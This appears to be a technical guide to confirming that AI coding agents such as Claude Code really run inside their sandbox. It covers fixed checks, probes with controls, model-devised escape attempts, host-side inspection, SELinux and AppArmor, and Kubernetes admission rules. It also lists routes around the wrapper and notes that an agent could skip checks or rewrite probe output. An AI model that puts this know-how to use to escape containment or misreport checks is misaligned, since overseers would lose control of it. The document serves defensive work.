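AppArmor, another Linux security system, attaches named profiles to programs. A process can usually read the name of its own profile under `/proc/self/attr`. This helps when the profile is the sandbox, but not with bubblewrap. On systems that stop ordinary programs from creating namespaces, Anthropic tells users to add an AppArmor profile that lets `bwrap` do so. This profile applies to `bwrap` but not to the commands it runs in the sandbox, so those commands won't find it under `/proc/self/attr`. The profile's presence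 on disk shows only that someone followed the installation instructions.

macOS has no /proc. Its system library contains a function, sandbox_check, that can report whether a process is under a Seatbelt profile. Apple doesn't document it for outside developers, so a check that relies on it could stop working after a system update. A yes also doesn't identify the profile, and a strict profile and one that allows nearly everything would give the same answer.

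### claude-sandbox's 18 checks

claude-sandbox offers a command, /verify-sandbox, that runs 18 fixed checks against the current session. If all of them pass, it goes on to ten attempts at breaking out. Any failure names the restriction concerned and makes the command exit with an error, so a project can also run it automatically when it builds its software.

The table follows the summaries in claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* and gives the likely result of each check in an unwrapped session. The exact commands are in a separate specification file and may be stricter than the summaries.

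| Check | What it tests | Likely result without the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | IS_SANDBOX is 1 | Fails, unless something else set the variable |
| 02 | NoNewPrivs is 1 | Fails, unless the container already set the bit |
| 03 | The home directory has only approved entries | Fails on almost any machine in use |
| 04, 05 | GH_TOKEN and DISPLAY are empty | Passes if the user never set them |
| 06 | CapEff is all zeros | Fails for an administrator, passes for an ordinary user |
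| 07 | NSpid has at least two numbers | Fails in a normal dev container |
| 08, 09 | Two namespace links have the right form | Passes everywhere |
| 10 | /dev is a fresh in-memory file system | Passes if the check looks only at the type of file system |
| 11 | /tmp has no VS Code sockets | Passes if VS Code isn't running |
| 12, 13 | /run/user and /run/secrets are empty | Passes if there was nothing there to hide |
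| 14, 15 | .netrc and .Xauthority are empty | Probably passes if the user has no such files |
| 16 | git uses the wrapper's configuration | Fails |
| 17 | Only the current project is exposed, unless the user allowed more | Depends on the container's layout |
| 18 | The wrapper's code reads its settings from /etc | Passes, because the check examines the wrapper and not the session |

The full set of checks should work well for detecting an unwrapped launch. In the updater incident, checks 01, 02, 03, 07 and 16 would probably all have failed, and one failure is enough to detect the problem. Check 18 would have passed because the wrapper's code was intact.

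Whether check 06 can detect the sandbox depends on the user the agent runs as. claude-sandbox is intended for dev containers run by Podman or Docker without administrator rights on the host, and its documentation gives the home directory as /root. The agent's user is therefore probably an administrator within the container, with some capabilities that the sandbox removes. In a dev container with an ordinary user, the check would pass with or without the sandbox.

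The weaker checks matter more when a single restriction breaks. Suppose a developer edits the wrapper and accidentally deletes the bwrap option that creates a new IPC namespace, which separates some channels that programs use to exchange data. The project's mapping assigns this option to check 08, but the link that check looks for, of the form "ipc:[number]", exists with or without the new namespace. The other restrictions still work, so the command would report 18 passes with one restriction missing.

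Checks 04 and 05 have a similar weakness. If the user never had a GH_TOKEN, an empty value inside the sandbox doesn't show that the wrapper removed anything. The developer could set a harmless test variable before launch and check that it is missing inside the sandbox. The project prefers to test the code that builds the bwrap command, with credentials present in the environment, to confirm that none end up in the command. In June 2026 it listed those tests as still to do.

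Checks 05, 11, 14 and 15 are likely to be easier to pass in automatic runs on a build machine, which usually has no VS Code session, display or personal credential files for them to find.

claude-sandbox's *Verify the sandbox* explains that the command is available only when Claude's working directory is the project's own copy of claude-sandbox, unless the user has installed the commands elsewhere. Someone who opens a new session in that directory to run the checks is testing that session, not the one they use for daily work.

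### Comparing with a value from before the launch

Checks 08 and 09 need only a small repair. For the IPC namespace it could work like this:

1. Before calling bwrap, the wrapper reads its own link at /proc/self/ns/ipc and finds, say, "ipc:[4026532001]".
2. It saves this value where the sandboxed agent can read but not change it, such as in /etc.
3. Inside the sandbox, the check reads its own link and compares it with the saved value.
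4. If the two differ, the process is in another namespace. If they match, or the saved value is missing, the check fails.

In an unwrapped session, the agent is still in the original namespace, so the values match and the check fails as it should. Deleting a bwrap option would also make the values match, which the current summary of check 08 wouldn't detect.

The saved value must come from the current run of the container. If the container restarts, it gets new namespaces but may keep the old file in /etc. An unwrapped agent's link would then differ from the outdated value, and the check would wrongly pass. A startup script that rewrites the file each time would prevent this.

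The check can't read the namespace link of a process outside the sandbox instead. Linux lets a process read another's namespace links only if it has permission to inspect that process, and the sandbox normally removes that permission.

The same comparison would help check the network, which none of the 18 checks covers. The agent's network namespace identifier would differ from the saved one if claude-sandbox's network restriction were on, and match it if the restriction were off. But a different identifier wouldn't show that internal addresses are unreachable, because a new namespace can still have a route to them. The project lists a check of both the namespace and the blocked routes as a possible future addition.

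### How much a passed check is worth

A hypothetical example shows why the result without the sandbox matters so much. Suppose that out of 10,000 launches, 1% are unwrapped, and that wrapped launches always pass the check. Then 9,900 launches are wrapped and pass, and 100 are unwrapped.

If u is the share of launches that are unwrapped and q is the chance that an unwrapped launch passes, then the share of passing launches that are unwrapped is

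u × q / (u × q + (1 − u))

If unwrapped launches also always pass, q is 1 and the result stays at 1%, as it does with checks 08 and 09. If unwrapped launches pass 5% of the time, five of the 100 get through, and they make up 5 of the 9,905 launches that pass, or about 0.05%.

Adding a second check with the same 5% rate lowers the combined rate to 0.25% (5% of 5%) only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons.

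| Checks used | Unwrapped launches that pass, out of 100 | Share of passing launches that are unwrapped |
|---|---|---|
| One that always passes | 100 | 1% |
| One that unwrapped launches pass 5% of the time | 5 | 0.05% |
| Two at 5%, with unrelated causes | 0.25 | 0.0025% |
| Two at 5%, both reading the same marker | 5 | 0.05% |
| Two at 5%, where a wrong marker causes four of each check's five errors | About 4 | 0.04% |

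When both checks read IS_SANDBOX, the second adds nothing, because it is wrong about the same five launches as the first. In the last row, each check also has one error of its own, which the other nearly always catches. The four launches with a wrong marker still pass both.

Kernel facts can also have a common cause. Suppose someone starts the agent without claude-sandbox's wrapper but with Claude Code's built-in sandbox on, then runs the checks as shell commands. The built-in sandbox also uses bubblewrap, so those commands would have NoNewPrivs set to 1, and perhaps new namespaces, while the agent itself was unrestricted. Several checks could pass because of the built-in sandbox. The git configuration check would probably still fail, since only claude-sandbox's wrapper sets that configuration.

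The example also assumes that correctly wrapped launches never fail the check. If 1% of them did, for instance because a system update changed how /proc is mounted, the 10,000 launches would produce 99 false alarms and 95 real ones, and users might start to ignore the alarms.

### Asking the agent

Docker's documentation answers the question "How do I know if my agent is running in a sandbox?" with "Ask the agent." It says the agent can see whether it is in a sandbox, and suggests that Claude Code users type "/btw are you running in a sandbox?", which asks without interrupting a task.

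The advice is reasonable enough for Docker's product. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine that lacks most of the files on the user's computer, so an agent that inspects its environment should easily recognise it. Agents can learn a lot about where they are running. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a sandboxed agent could identify the institute by name.

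The value of an agent's answer about its own confinement depends on the evidence behind it. The agent may have run a command and read the kernel's records, seen a marker, repeated a line from its instructions, or guessed. A plain "yes" looks the same in all four cases. If the agent answers a side question without running a command, it can draw only on what is already in the conversation.

The instructions can be wrong, as they were in Irregular's security tests. If someone had asked Claude at the start of a run whether it was cut off from the internet, it would probably have said yes, because its developer had just told it that.

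The user can get better evidence by asking the agent to run a particular command, such as one that prints /proc/self/status, and show the complete output. The user can then compare the values with those of an ordinary process. These values come from the kernel, but they describe the command, which may run under different restrictions from the agent.

Even /verify-sandbox relies partly on the agent. Its specification is a text file with instructions for Claude on which checks to run and how to report them, so the model could in principle skip a check or misstate a result. The session-start check is an ordinary script that Claude Code runs directly, so the model has no part in deciding whether it passes.

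## How is containment tested by attempting a forbidden action?

A probe is a harmless attempt at something the sandbox should forbid, such as creating an empty file in the user's home directory. If the file appears there, the sandbox isn't restricting that process's writes, whatever value IS_SANDBOX has.

A marker records only that a setup step took place. A probe tests whether the sandbox blocks a forbidden action, which it does only if the wrapper ran, the settings loaded, the helper programs were present and the rule covers the path in question. One probe can therefore catch faults with different causes. For example, some builds of Claude Code lacked the helper that blocks Unix sockets. In those builds a marker would have looked normal, but an attempt to open such a socket would have succeeded.

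A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because an action can fail for many reasons unrelated to a sandbox.

### Claude Code's procedure

In Anthropic's procedure for confirming that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, the user asks Claude to run a set of test commands. One of them uses touch to try to create an empty file, ~/sandbox-probe, in the home directory. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, so touch should fail. If it succeeds and the user hasn't made the home directory writable, Anthropic says to delete the file and run /sandbox to check that the sandbox is on and its dependencies are installed.

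Claude has to run the commands itself, because shell commands that users type directly at Claude Code's ! prompt usually run outside the sandbox. A user who types the touch command there will usually create the file even if the sandbox works, and may wrongly conclude that it is broken. A loosely worded request, such as "create a file in my home directory", can cause the same mistake, because Claude may use its file-writing tool, which also works outside the sandbox.

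After the command fails, Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. Anthropic tells users to decline, since a successful retry shows only what an unsandboxed command can do.

But the user doesn't always get the chance to decline. In bypassPermissions mode, the retry runs without a prompt, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves it. In auto mode, a separate model approves or rejects it. To be prompted during the test, the user could switch to Manual mode and check that no allow rule covers touch. They could also set allowUnsandboxedCommands to false, which makes Claude Code ignore requests for an unsandboxed retry.

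The sandbox and its settings determine which actions are forbidden. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a default that allows reading the entire computer except certain denied directories, so reading an ordinary file in the home directory should succeed. Users can also turn off the file restrictions while keeping the network ones, in which case `touch` succeeds even with the sandbox on.

Under claude-sandbox, touch would probably succeed as well, because the agent gets a temporary home directory instead of the real one. The user can check whether the file reached the real home directory by looking for it from a terminal outside the sandbox, which also avoids relying on Claude's account of what happened.

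### Controls for a failed probe

A working sandbox would make the `touch` command fail, but so would a full disk or a mistyped path. To tell these causes apart, the tester needs controls, which are comparison runs with a known correct result.

| | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Must fail | Must succeed |
| Permitted action | Must succeed | Should succeed, or the test itself is faulty |

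Running the forbidden action outside the sandbox shows what result the probe gives there. Running a similar but permitted action inside the sandbox shows that the process can perform actions of that kind.

For a file write, the test could go like this:

1. In a separate terminal, the user creates a file in the home directory and deletes it again.
2. Claude runs touch on ~/sandbox-probe as a shell command. This should fail.
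3. Claude runs touch on a new file in the project directory. This should succeed.
4. From the separate terminal, the user checks that only the second file exists, then deletes it.

Linux can make a disk read-only after an error. If this happens to the disk with the home directory and the project is on another disk, step 2 fails and step 3 succeeds even without a sandbox, just as they would in a working one. Only step 1 reveals the problem. A badly chosen target can make the test equally misleading on a healthy computer. An ordinary user can't write to /etc with or without a sandbox, so a failed write there is no evidence of one.

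Network probes give false passes more easily. The script in Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* requests a page from example.com with a five-second limit. If the request fails for any reason, the script prints EXPECTED_PUBLIC_BLOCK. It would report a block on a laptop that had no sandbox but had its Wi-Fi off. It would also report one if the site returned an error page, because the script sets curl, the program that makes the request, to treat error pages as failures. Aident does warn readers not to accept a single failed request as proof.

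With both controls, the results separate the likely causes:

| Situation | Forbidden site, inside | Forbidden site, outside | Permitted site, inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox works | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No sandbox | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No sandbox, computer offline | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No sandbox, forbidden site down | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The sandbox's proxy has crashed | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

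The last row applies to sandboxes like Claude Code's, which send network traffic through a proxy, a relay program that decides which domains a command may reach. If the proxy crashes, every request fails, including the forbidden one, so any error in the list of permitted domains would go unnoticed until the proxy was running again.

Claude Code makes this easier to diagnose by naming the denied host in the command's result. It may also ask the user to approve a domain the first time a command tries to reach it. The user has to refuse, because approval would lift the restriction being tested.

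Some network probes raise false alarms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs agents on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that in some Hawk sandboxes, a connection opens before the proxy has reached the other computer, and looking up a site's name returns a stand-in address whether or not the site exists. A probe that counted an open connection or a successful lookup as access would wrongly report a leak. Fetching a page and checking that it contains the expected content would avoid this.

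### Hidden files and other refusals

A test that tries to read a forbidden file needs its own kind of control, because a sandbox may hide the file instead of refusing access to it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, part of a framework for open-source maintainers who work with coding agents, explains that a blocked read gives "Operation not permitted" on macOS, but under bubblewrap on Linux it can give "No such file or directory", as it would for a file that never existed. A test that looks for cloud credentials will therefore pass on any computer that has none, even without a sandbox.

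Apache Magpie tests containment with a sentinel, a file in the home directory that the user knows exists and that the sandbox should hide, such as the shell's startup file. If there is no sentinel, the agent must report the test as inconclusive until the user has listed the files from their own terminal. Two permitted actions, a read and a write inside the project, must also succeed.

The probe checks only whether a file is readable and never prints its contents. If the sandbox is broken, printing a credential file would put the credentials into the agent's conversation.

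A refusal can also come from something other than the sandbox. Apache Magpie's quick test has the agent request example.com and expects a denial, but the denial comes from a permission rule in Claude Code. That rule would block the same curl command with the sandbox off, so the test checks the rule and provides little evidence about the sandbox. To find out which one caused the denial, the user could briefly turn the sandbox off and repeat the request with the permission rules unchanged.

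According to Apache Magpie, Claude Code can also recognise a forbidden path in the text of a command and refuse the command before it reaches the operating system. Error messages don't always identify the cause. In one example from Apache Magpie's troubleshooting guide, the sandbox blocks access to the program that holds the user's login keys, and the user sees a message that the program is unreachable.

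### Ten probes devised by the model

Fixed probes test only what their author thought of. The /verify-sandbox command in claude-sandbox therefore has a second phase, in which Claude devises and runs ten escape attempts. Each attempt must differ from the others and from the 18 fixed checks, and Claude is asked to favour unusual ideas.

Running this phase only after the fixed checks have passed is sensible, since in an unwrapped session the attempts would run with the user's full access. Claude then puts each result in one of three classes:

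- Blocked means that the attempt failed in the way the sandbox should make it fail.
- Escaped means that it succeeded in a way that violates the project's threat model, for instance by reading a credential on the host. One such result makes the whole command exit with an error.
- Inconclusive means that there was no error but also no demonstrated breach. Claude suggests a follow-up, and the exit code doesn't change.

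If all ten are blocked, the command reports that the sandbox is OK. But if all ten are inconclusive, it still exits without an error. An automated build that checks only the exit code would treat the two outcomes alike.

The "blocked" class can also be unreliable, because claude-sandbox doesn't require a control outside the sandbox and accepts "file not found" as a block when the sandbox is supposed to hide the path. If the file was never on the computer, Claude could record a block that the sandbox didn't cause. Claude also designs, runs and grades the attempts, so a misunderstanding of the threat model could affect all three steps.

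The larger trade-off is between breadth and repeatability. If Monday's run finds an escape and Tuesday's run, after a fix, doesn't, the developer can't tell whether the fix worked or Claude tried other things. A run that finds no escape is also weak evidence of containment, because Claude may not have tried the action that would expose a flaw. If each run has a 20% chance of including an attempt that would expose a particular flaw, five independent runs would all miss it about 33% of the time (0.8^5). The real figure may well be higher, because the same model with the same instructions tends to try similar things each time.

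ControlPlane, a security company, takes the opposite approach with *sandbox-probe*, a program that runs a fixed series of tasks and reports which resources on the computer it could reach. Because the tasks stay the same, ControlPlane can run the program against different agents over time and publish what changed. The program covers only those tasks, and its optional fast mode skips some directories and can miss sockets in them.

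With a coding agent, the user has to ask the agent to run sandbox-probe. ControlPlane states that the tool does not currently guard against an agent that intercepts and rewrites the output. This limitation is acceptable for finding configuration faults, but not if the user suspects the agent itself.

The two approaches work best together. When a model-devised attempt succeeds, the developer can turn it into a fixed probe with proper controls and rerun it later to check whether the flaw has come back.

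### When to test

Even with good controls, a refused probe shows only that the sandbox refused one action, in one process, at one time. A blocked write to the home directory is no evidence that network access is also blocked, and any result can go out of date.

A test at installation catches missing packages and mistakes in the settings. It would not have caught claude-sandbox's updater problem, which began after a correct installation. Apache Magpie tells users to repeat its tests after every Claude Code upgrade, in case "a denial silently turns into an allow". Users may not know to do this when the program updates itself. By default, the framework also suggests checking the whole setup every week.

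Tests can also run in continuous integration, where a server builds and tests a project after each change. claude-sandbox recommends running /verify-sandbox this way. Doing so should catch many edits that remove a restriction from the wrapper before users install the new version. But the test checks only the build server, and a developer's laptop may have a different kernel, settings and PATH. Build servers also often run jobs in Docker containers, where Claude Code's own sandbox may need a nested mode. Anthropic warns that this mode considerably weakens security, so a result from such a server may not hold for a laptop.

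A probe at every launch would have exposed the updater problem in the first affected session. It has to be quick and shouldn't need a model. The wrapper could run it inside the new sandbox and then call exec on the agent, so the process that passed the test becomes the agent. This would catch a broken sandbox but not a missing one, because the probe doesn't run in an unwrapped launch.

To detect a launch without the sandbox, the probe has to be in something that runs whether or not the agent is sandboxed, such as a session-start hook. This works for claude-sandbox but not for Claude Code's built-in sandbox, because Claude Code always runs hooks outside it.

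The limits can also change after launch. If a user edits the lists of permitted paths during a Claude Code session, the next sandboxed command runs under the new lists. Some evaluation software changes the limits on purpose. Tensorlake, which provides sandboxes for agents, gives an example for the evaluation framework Harbor in which the environment starts with full internet access, the agent then works with access to two named hosts, and the final scoring step has no network access. A probe at startup would find an open connection even when the test is configured correctly, and it would not show what limits apply to the agent later, so each phase needs its own probe.

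### Before an AI evaluation

Evaluations of AI models raise the same problem on a larger scale, since one faulty setting can affect thousands of runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, handles a model's tool calls in its main process but often runs the shell commands they request in a sandbox. A network test in the main process would therefore not show whether the sandboxed commands can reach the network.

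The type of sandbox also matters. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* lists two types built into Inspect, "docker" and "local". The local type uses the same file system as the evaluation itself, and the institute says to use it only if the whole evaluation already runs in another sandbox. An evaluation can therefore have a "sandbox" in its settings without being separated from the host's files. The institute's sandboxing protocol also treats access to tools, protection of the host and access to the network as separate axes, so evidence about one does not settle the others.

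METR's Hawk runs Inspect evaluations and blocks the internet by default. METR says Hawk does not yet probe its sandboxes or validate their configuration automatically before a cybersecurity evaluation. METR tells users to generate the final network settings before a sensitive run and check that they permit only the intended destinations. When Hawk uses a proxy, the usual list of permitted domains is empty and the real list is in another file, so someone who checked only the usual list could wrongly conclude that a sandbox had no internet access.

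Reading the final settings helps confirm what someone asked for, but it can't show that the network enforces those settings. METR also warns that its description covers only the Kubernetes version of Hawk's sandbox, and that users of other providers must verify isolation themselves.

Hawk's design would suit a direct test with controls. Its runner, the trusted process that manages the evaluation, has open internet access, while the agent's commands run in the sandbox. Before the model starts, the runner could request a public page, which should succeed, and then have the sandbox make the same request, which should fail. The sandbox could then request a permitted service, which should succeed. In Irregular's misconfigured environment, the sandbox's request for the public page would probably have succeeded, exposing the open connection before any model used it.

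Such a test would add little to the running time. If every forbidden request took five seconds to time out, adding one to each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would take about 196 hours of machine time in total, but many of those runs probably lasted far longer than five seconds each.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators not only to verify the sandbox's configuration but also to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation begins. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape. People must supervise this closely, and the model must have instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

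This resembles claude-sandbox's second phase, but with more protection if an attempt succeeds. Anthropic recommends running the tests without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also recommends testing at length before an evaluation, because a weakness that a model rarely finds could still turn up in an evaluation that may have thousands of runs.

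## Can the launch be checked from outside, or an unwrapped launch be prevented?

Both are partly possible. An administrator can compare the agent's process with other processes on the machine, which a sandboxed agent usually can't do itself. The operating system can also restrict a program as it starts, without a wrapper. But each measure misses some launches, and several miss a fresh copy of the agent in an unexpected folder.

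### Claude Code's report on its background service

The shell command `claude daemon status` prints the same comparison as /status between the configured wrapper and the running background service, so a script can collect it from many machines. According to Anthropic, the command also works after someone unsets CLAUDE_CODE_PROCESS_WRAPPER, when /status no longer shows the comparison.

If an administrator deploys the setting while an unwrapped service is running, both commands should show the mismatch. The administrator can then run `claude daemon stop --any`, and the next command that needs the service will start a wrapped one.

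/status can report a mismatch even when the service started through the wrapper. This happens if the wrapper clears the environment and restores only an approved list of variables that omits CLAUDE_CODE_PROCESS_WRAPPER. The comparison also covers only the background service, not sessions that the user started from a terminal or a link.

Some of Claude Code's background helpers normally appear in process monitors as "claude bg-pty-host" and "claude bg-spare". These names disappear when a wrapper starts the helpers, because its call to exec rebuilds the argument list. On a machine that should use a wrapper, a helper with one of these names probably started without it. A missing name is weaker evidence that the helper was sandboxed, since a script that calls exec without setting up a sandbox also removes the name.

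### The container runtime's record

A container runtime, such as Docker, creates containers and records each one's settings, which an administrator can look up for a given process. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor* describes how a product that identifies running programs does this. The product reads the container's ID from the process's cgroup path, which names the group the kernel has put the process in, and then requests the container's details from Docker or Podman.

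This record would not have helped claude-sandbox during the updater incident. The wrapped and unwrapped sessions ran in the same dev container, and Bubblewrap works inside the container without involving the runtime, so the runtime had the same record for both.

The record is more useful when the runtime itself provides the sandbox. In Kubernetes, each pod (a group of containers that run together) can have a runtime class, which selects one of the cluster's runtimes. *KEP-585*, the proposal that introduced runtime classes, gives sandboxes as the main reason for them. One such sandbox is gVisor, which handles a container's system calls itself so that most never reach the host's kernel.

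Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running AI agents, provides a command that lists each pod's runtime class. But the list shows only what each pod requested. Switch's *Isolate pods with gVisor*, a guide for a cloud service, therefore adds two checks:

- The administrator confirms that the class named "gvisor" points to gVisor's program, runsc. The name alone proves nothing, since a class with that name could point to an ordinary runtime.
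- The administrator opens a temporary debugging container in the pod and runs dmesg, which prints the kernel's messages. Under gVisor, those messages come from gVisor and not from the host's kernel.

### The host's view of a process

On Linux, an administrator can read the kernel's records for every process on the machine. Cook's *proc* added NoNewPrivs to these records so people could examine it the same way as a process's seccomp state.

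The administrator can also compare the namespaces of two running processes directly, without a value saved before the launch. For claude-sandbox, the comparison could go like this:

1. The administrator lists the processes that are running the Claude program, searching by program file because displayed names can change.
2. For each one, the administrator reads the link for its IPC namespace and the same link for an ordinary shell in the same dev container.
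3. If the two links match, the agent lacks the separate namespace that bubblewrap should have given it.

The second process has to be in the same container. The container has its own namespaces, so every program in it would appear isolated when compared with a process outside.

The kernel's record of each process also gives the number of its parent, in a field called PPid. In the Linux man-pages example, a shell with number 17248 has parent 17200. An administrator who follows these numbers upwards can often find out whether a terminal, a browser or a background service started the agent.

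Process ancestry is poor evidence that the wrapper ran, though. A wrapper that follows Anthropic's rules becomes Claude Code when it calls exec, so it doesn't appear among the agent's ancestors even after a correct launch. Linux also gives a process a new parent if its original parent exits, which erases the original link.

Scans can miss short sessions. If scans run once a minute, a ten-second unwrapped session has about a 17% chance of overlapping with one. The namespace numbers a scan reads also don't show which files the agent can reach.

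### Moving the program and stopping its updates

claude-sandbox tries to prevent unwrapped launches by keeping the real program off PATH, in /usr/libexec/claude-sandbox, and by turning off the updater that once put a copy back.

Two entries in Claude Code's managed settings disable the updater. The claude-sandbox project calls this removing the root cause. At each upgrade, its installer moves the new version of Claude Code off PATH and restores the wrapper.

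These steps should prevent a repeat of the updater incident, but they don't stop anyone from starting the program by its full path. The wrapper runs with the user's rights, so if an administrator removed the user's permission to run the real program, the wrapper would stop working too. A user who runs Anthropic's installer by hand also gets a new copy of the program in the old folder.

### Restrictions that the kernel applies when a program starts

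AppArmor and SELinux are Linux security systems that can restrict a program according to its file. The kernel applies the restrictions during exec, so they can cover programs started from a link, a browser or a background service. This comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that a protection always be invoked than relying on a search through PATH does. There are exceptions, which differ between the two systems.

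SELinux gives each process a label called a domain, and each file a label called a type. A new process normally inherits its parent's domain. Gentoo Wiki's *How does a process get into a certain context* explains how an administrator can define a transition to a different domain, which the kernel allows only under three conditions:

- The original domain has permission to execute the file.
- The policy marks the file's type as an entry point for the new domain.
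- The original domain has permission to enter the new one.

Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* gives the example of passwd, which changes passwords. When a user runs it, the process moves from the shell's domain to passwd_t, which is allowed to edit the password file. The mail program sendmail has no reason to change passwords, so the policy doesn't let it enter passwd_t.

For a coding agent, an administrator could create a domain, agent_t, that allows only the access the agent needs, and a rule that moves the agent into that domain when a user's shell starts it. A background service started by the system starts from a different domain, so it needs its own rule. The command described in *sepolicy-transition(8)* lists how processes in one domain can reach another, which would help the administrator find missing rules.

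If a rule is missing, the agent may run in the caller's domain, without the intended restrictions, or fail to start, depending on the caller's other permissions. To make the start fail, the administrator has to deny the caller permission to execute the file without a transition.

AppArmor usually selects restrictions by the program's path. According to SUSE's *Profile components and syntax*, a standard profile applies whenever an unconfined process executes the program at that path. If the caller already has a profile, that profile's rules determine whether the agent runs under its own profile, under the caller's, or without one. A code editor whose profile lets the agent run without one could therefore start an unrestricted agent.

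SELinux and AppArmor also treat new copies of a program differently. In the updater incident, the new copy appeared at ~/.local/bin/claude. Under SELinux, a new file normally takes its folder's type until someone relabels it, even if the policy lists a different type for that path. The copy would probably have had an ordinary home-folder type, and the transition to agent_t would not have happened. An AppArmor profile that covered ~/.local/bin/claude would have applied to the new file immediately. A copy in another folder could escape both the SELinux transition and the AppArmor profile.

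An administrator could forbid programs from running in home folders altogether, but developers often build and test their own programs there.

AppArmor profiles can also be present without restricting anything. In complain mode, AppArmor logs actions that break the profile's rules but mostly allows them. A profile without a path never applies automatically, so its presence in a list of loaded profiles doesn't prove that it covers the agent.

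Even a working AppArmor profile doesn't do everything a wrapper does. claude-sandbox removes tokens from the agent's environment variables before launch. An agent started directly would inherit a GitHub token from the user's shell. AppArmor could block access to the file where the user keeps the token, but the agent would already have a copy in its environment.

### Rejecting pods without a sandbox

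Kubernetes can check a request before it creates anything, in a step called admission control. The Agent Sandbox project adds a type of Kubernetes object, called a Sandbox, for running agents. Its *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* uses admission control to require gVisor. If someone tries to create a Sandbox without the runtime class "gvisor", Kubernetes rejects the request with an error that names the missing setting.

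The policy also rejects requests that would weaken the isolation in other ways, for example by giving a container access to the host's network or folders. It checks the containers that run briefly during setup as well as the main one, because a user could otherwise run a privileged setup container before a well-restricted agent.

An admission rule helps when someone forgets to set the runtime. According to Solace's *Sandbox Pod Runtimes*, documentation for a platform that runs agents, the runtime settings are empty by default, and an empty value selects the cluster's ordinary runtime. A rule that covered those pods would turn the omission into an error at launch.

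Agent Sandbox's rule covers only Sandbox objects, so a user who is also allowed to create ordinary pods could run the same agent in one of those unless the administrator adds a rule for pods. Admission control acts only on requests, so agents already running when the administrator installed the policy keep running.

The project tests the policy by submitting one acceptable Sandbox and 17 that each break a rule. The tests use a real Kubernetes API server, the component that receives requests, but they don't need a full cluster. They can therefore confirm that Kubernetes rejects bad requests, but an administrator still needs a check such as Switch's dmesg test to confirm that gVisor works on the machines where the agents will run.

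### Credentials for confined processes only

Another approach lets an unwrapped agent start but withholds something it needs. A company could place its AI model or source code behind a service that requires a credential, and issue that credential to an agent only after another program has checked that the agent is confined.

SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs an identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE has a central server and a local service on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which would work like this for an agent:

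1. An administrator registers an identity for the agent with the server, along with facts that a process must match to receive it. SPIRE calls these facts selectors.
2. The local service proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document from Amazon's cloud or a key in a security chip.
3. The server sends the local service the registered identities for that machine and signed credentials for them.
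4. The agent connects to the local service and requests a credential.
5. The local service gets the agent's process number from the kernel, so the agent can't simply claim a different one.
6. Plugins use that number to collect facts about the process from the kernel, and about its container from the software that manages it.
7. The local service compares these facts with the selectors and releases the credential if they match.

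Whether this detects an unwrapped launch depends on the selectors. Cofide, a company that offers a version of SPIRE, says the facts available for an ordinary Linux process include the user, the program's path and a hash of its contents (a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes). If someone starts the real Claude program directly, all three can be the same as in a wrapped launch. SPIRE would then correctly identify the program and give the unsandboxed agent its credential.

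Neither a program's hash nor its path is evidence that it is running in a sandbox. Checking the hash can prevent an unapproved new version from getting a credential, but an exact copy in another folder has the same hash. Checking the path excludes that copy but allows a new version in the approved folder.

The selectors have to include one that matches only when the sandbox is in place. SPIRL's *Workload Attestation Methods* includes identification by systemd unit, the name under which Linux runs a background service. If an administrator restricts that unit, a copy of the agent that a user starts from a terminal runs outside it and wouldn't match. For claude-sandbox, someone could write a SPIRE plugin that compares the agent's namespaces with those of an ordinary process. But a user could also get different namespaces by running bubblewrap with looser rules, so the plugin would need to check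 more than whether the namespaces differ.

Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes a design that comes closer to checking confinement. Edera runs programs in virtual machines that it calls zones. Before a zone can issue credentials, the SPIRE server contacts Edera's management program on the host to confirm that Edera launched the zone. The program's response includes hashes of the zone's kernel and startup files, so the administrator can require an exact version of both. Programs inside the zone do not contribute to this response. The feature is at an early stage and off by default.

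The service that holds the model or the source code has to refuse requests without the right credential, because SPIRE doesn't block access to anything. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts both projects, states that neither project attempts to enforce policy. If the service also accepts the user's ordinary password, an unwrapped agent can use that instead.

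A credential can also leave the sandbox after it is released. Edera can place it in a read-only file for programs that don't support SPIFFE, but a program that can read the file can usually copy its contents. Giving credentials short lifetimes limits how long an unwrapped agent could use a copy.

### The measures against four routes

The table shows how each measure handles four ways around the wrapper. In a direct start, someone runs the real program by its full path. A changed setting means someone has removed or altered the configuration that provides the protection.

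| Measure | Direct start | Background service | Fresh copy | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `claude daemon status` | Misses it | Shows a service that doesn't match the setting | Misses sessions that users start from it | Warns until the service restarts |
| Container runtime's record | Shows the container, not a wrapper inside it | Same | Same | Shows changed container settings |
| Host's view of processes | Detects it during a scan | Detects it during a scan | Detects it if the search includes the copy | Detects missing namespaces, but not looser file rules |
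| Program off PATH, updater off | Doesn't stop it | Depends on how the service started | Stops the updater's copies, not manual ones | An administrator can turn updates back on |
| SELinux transition | Restricts it if a rule covers the caller | Needs a rule for the service's domain | Usually misses it until someone relabels the file | Agent settings have no effect, but policy changes do |
| AppArmor profile | Restricts it if the caller is unconfined | Same | Restricts it only at a path the profile covers | Agent settings have no effect, but profile changes do |
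| Kubernetes admission rule | Restricted inside an approved pod | Restricted inside an approved pod | Restricted inside an approved pod | Rejects a new request without gVisor |
| Conditional credentials | Withholds them if the selectors require the sandbox | Same | Same | Withholds them if the selectors include that setting |

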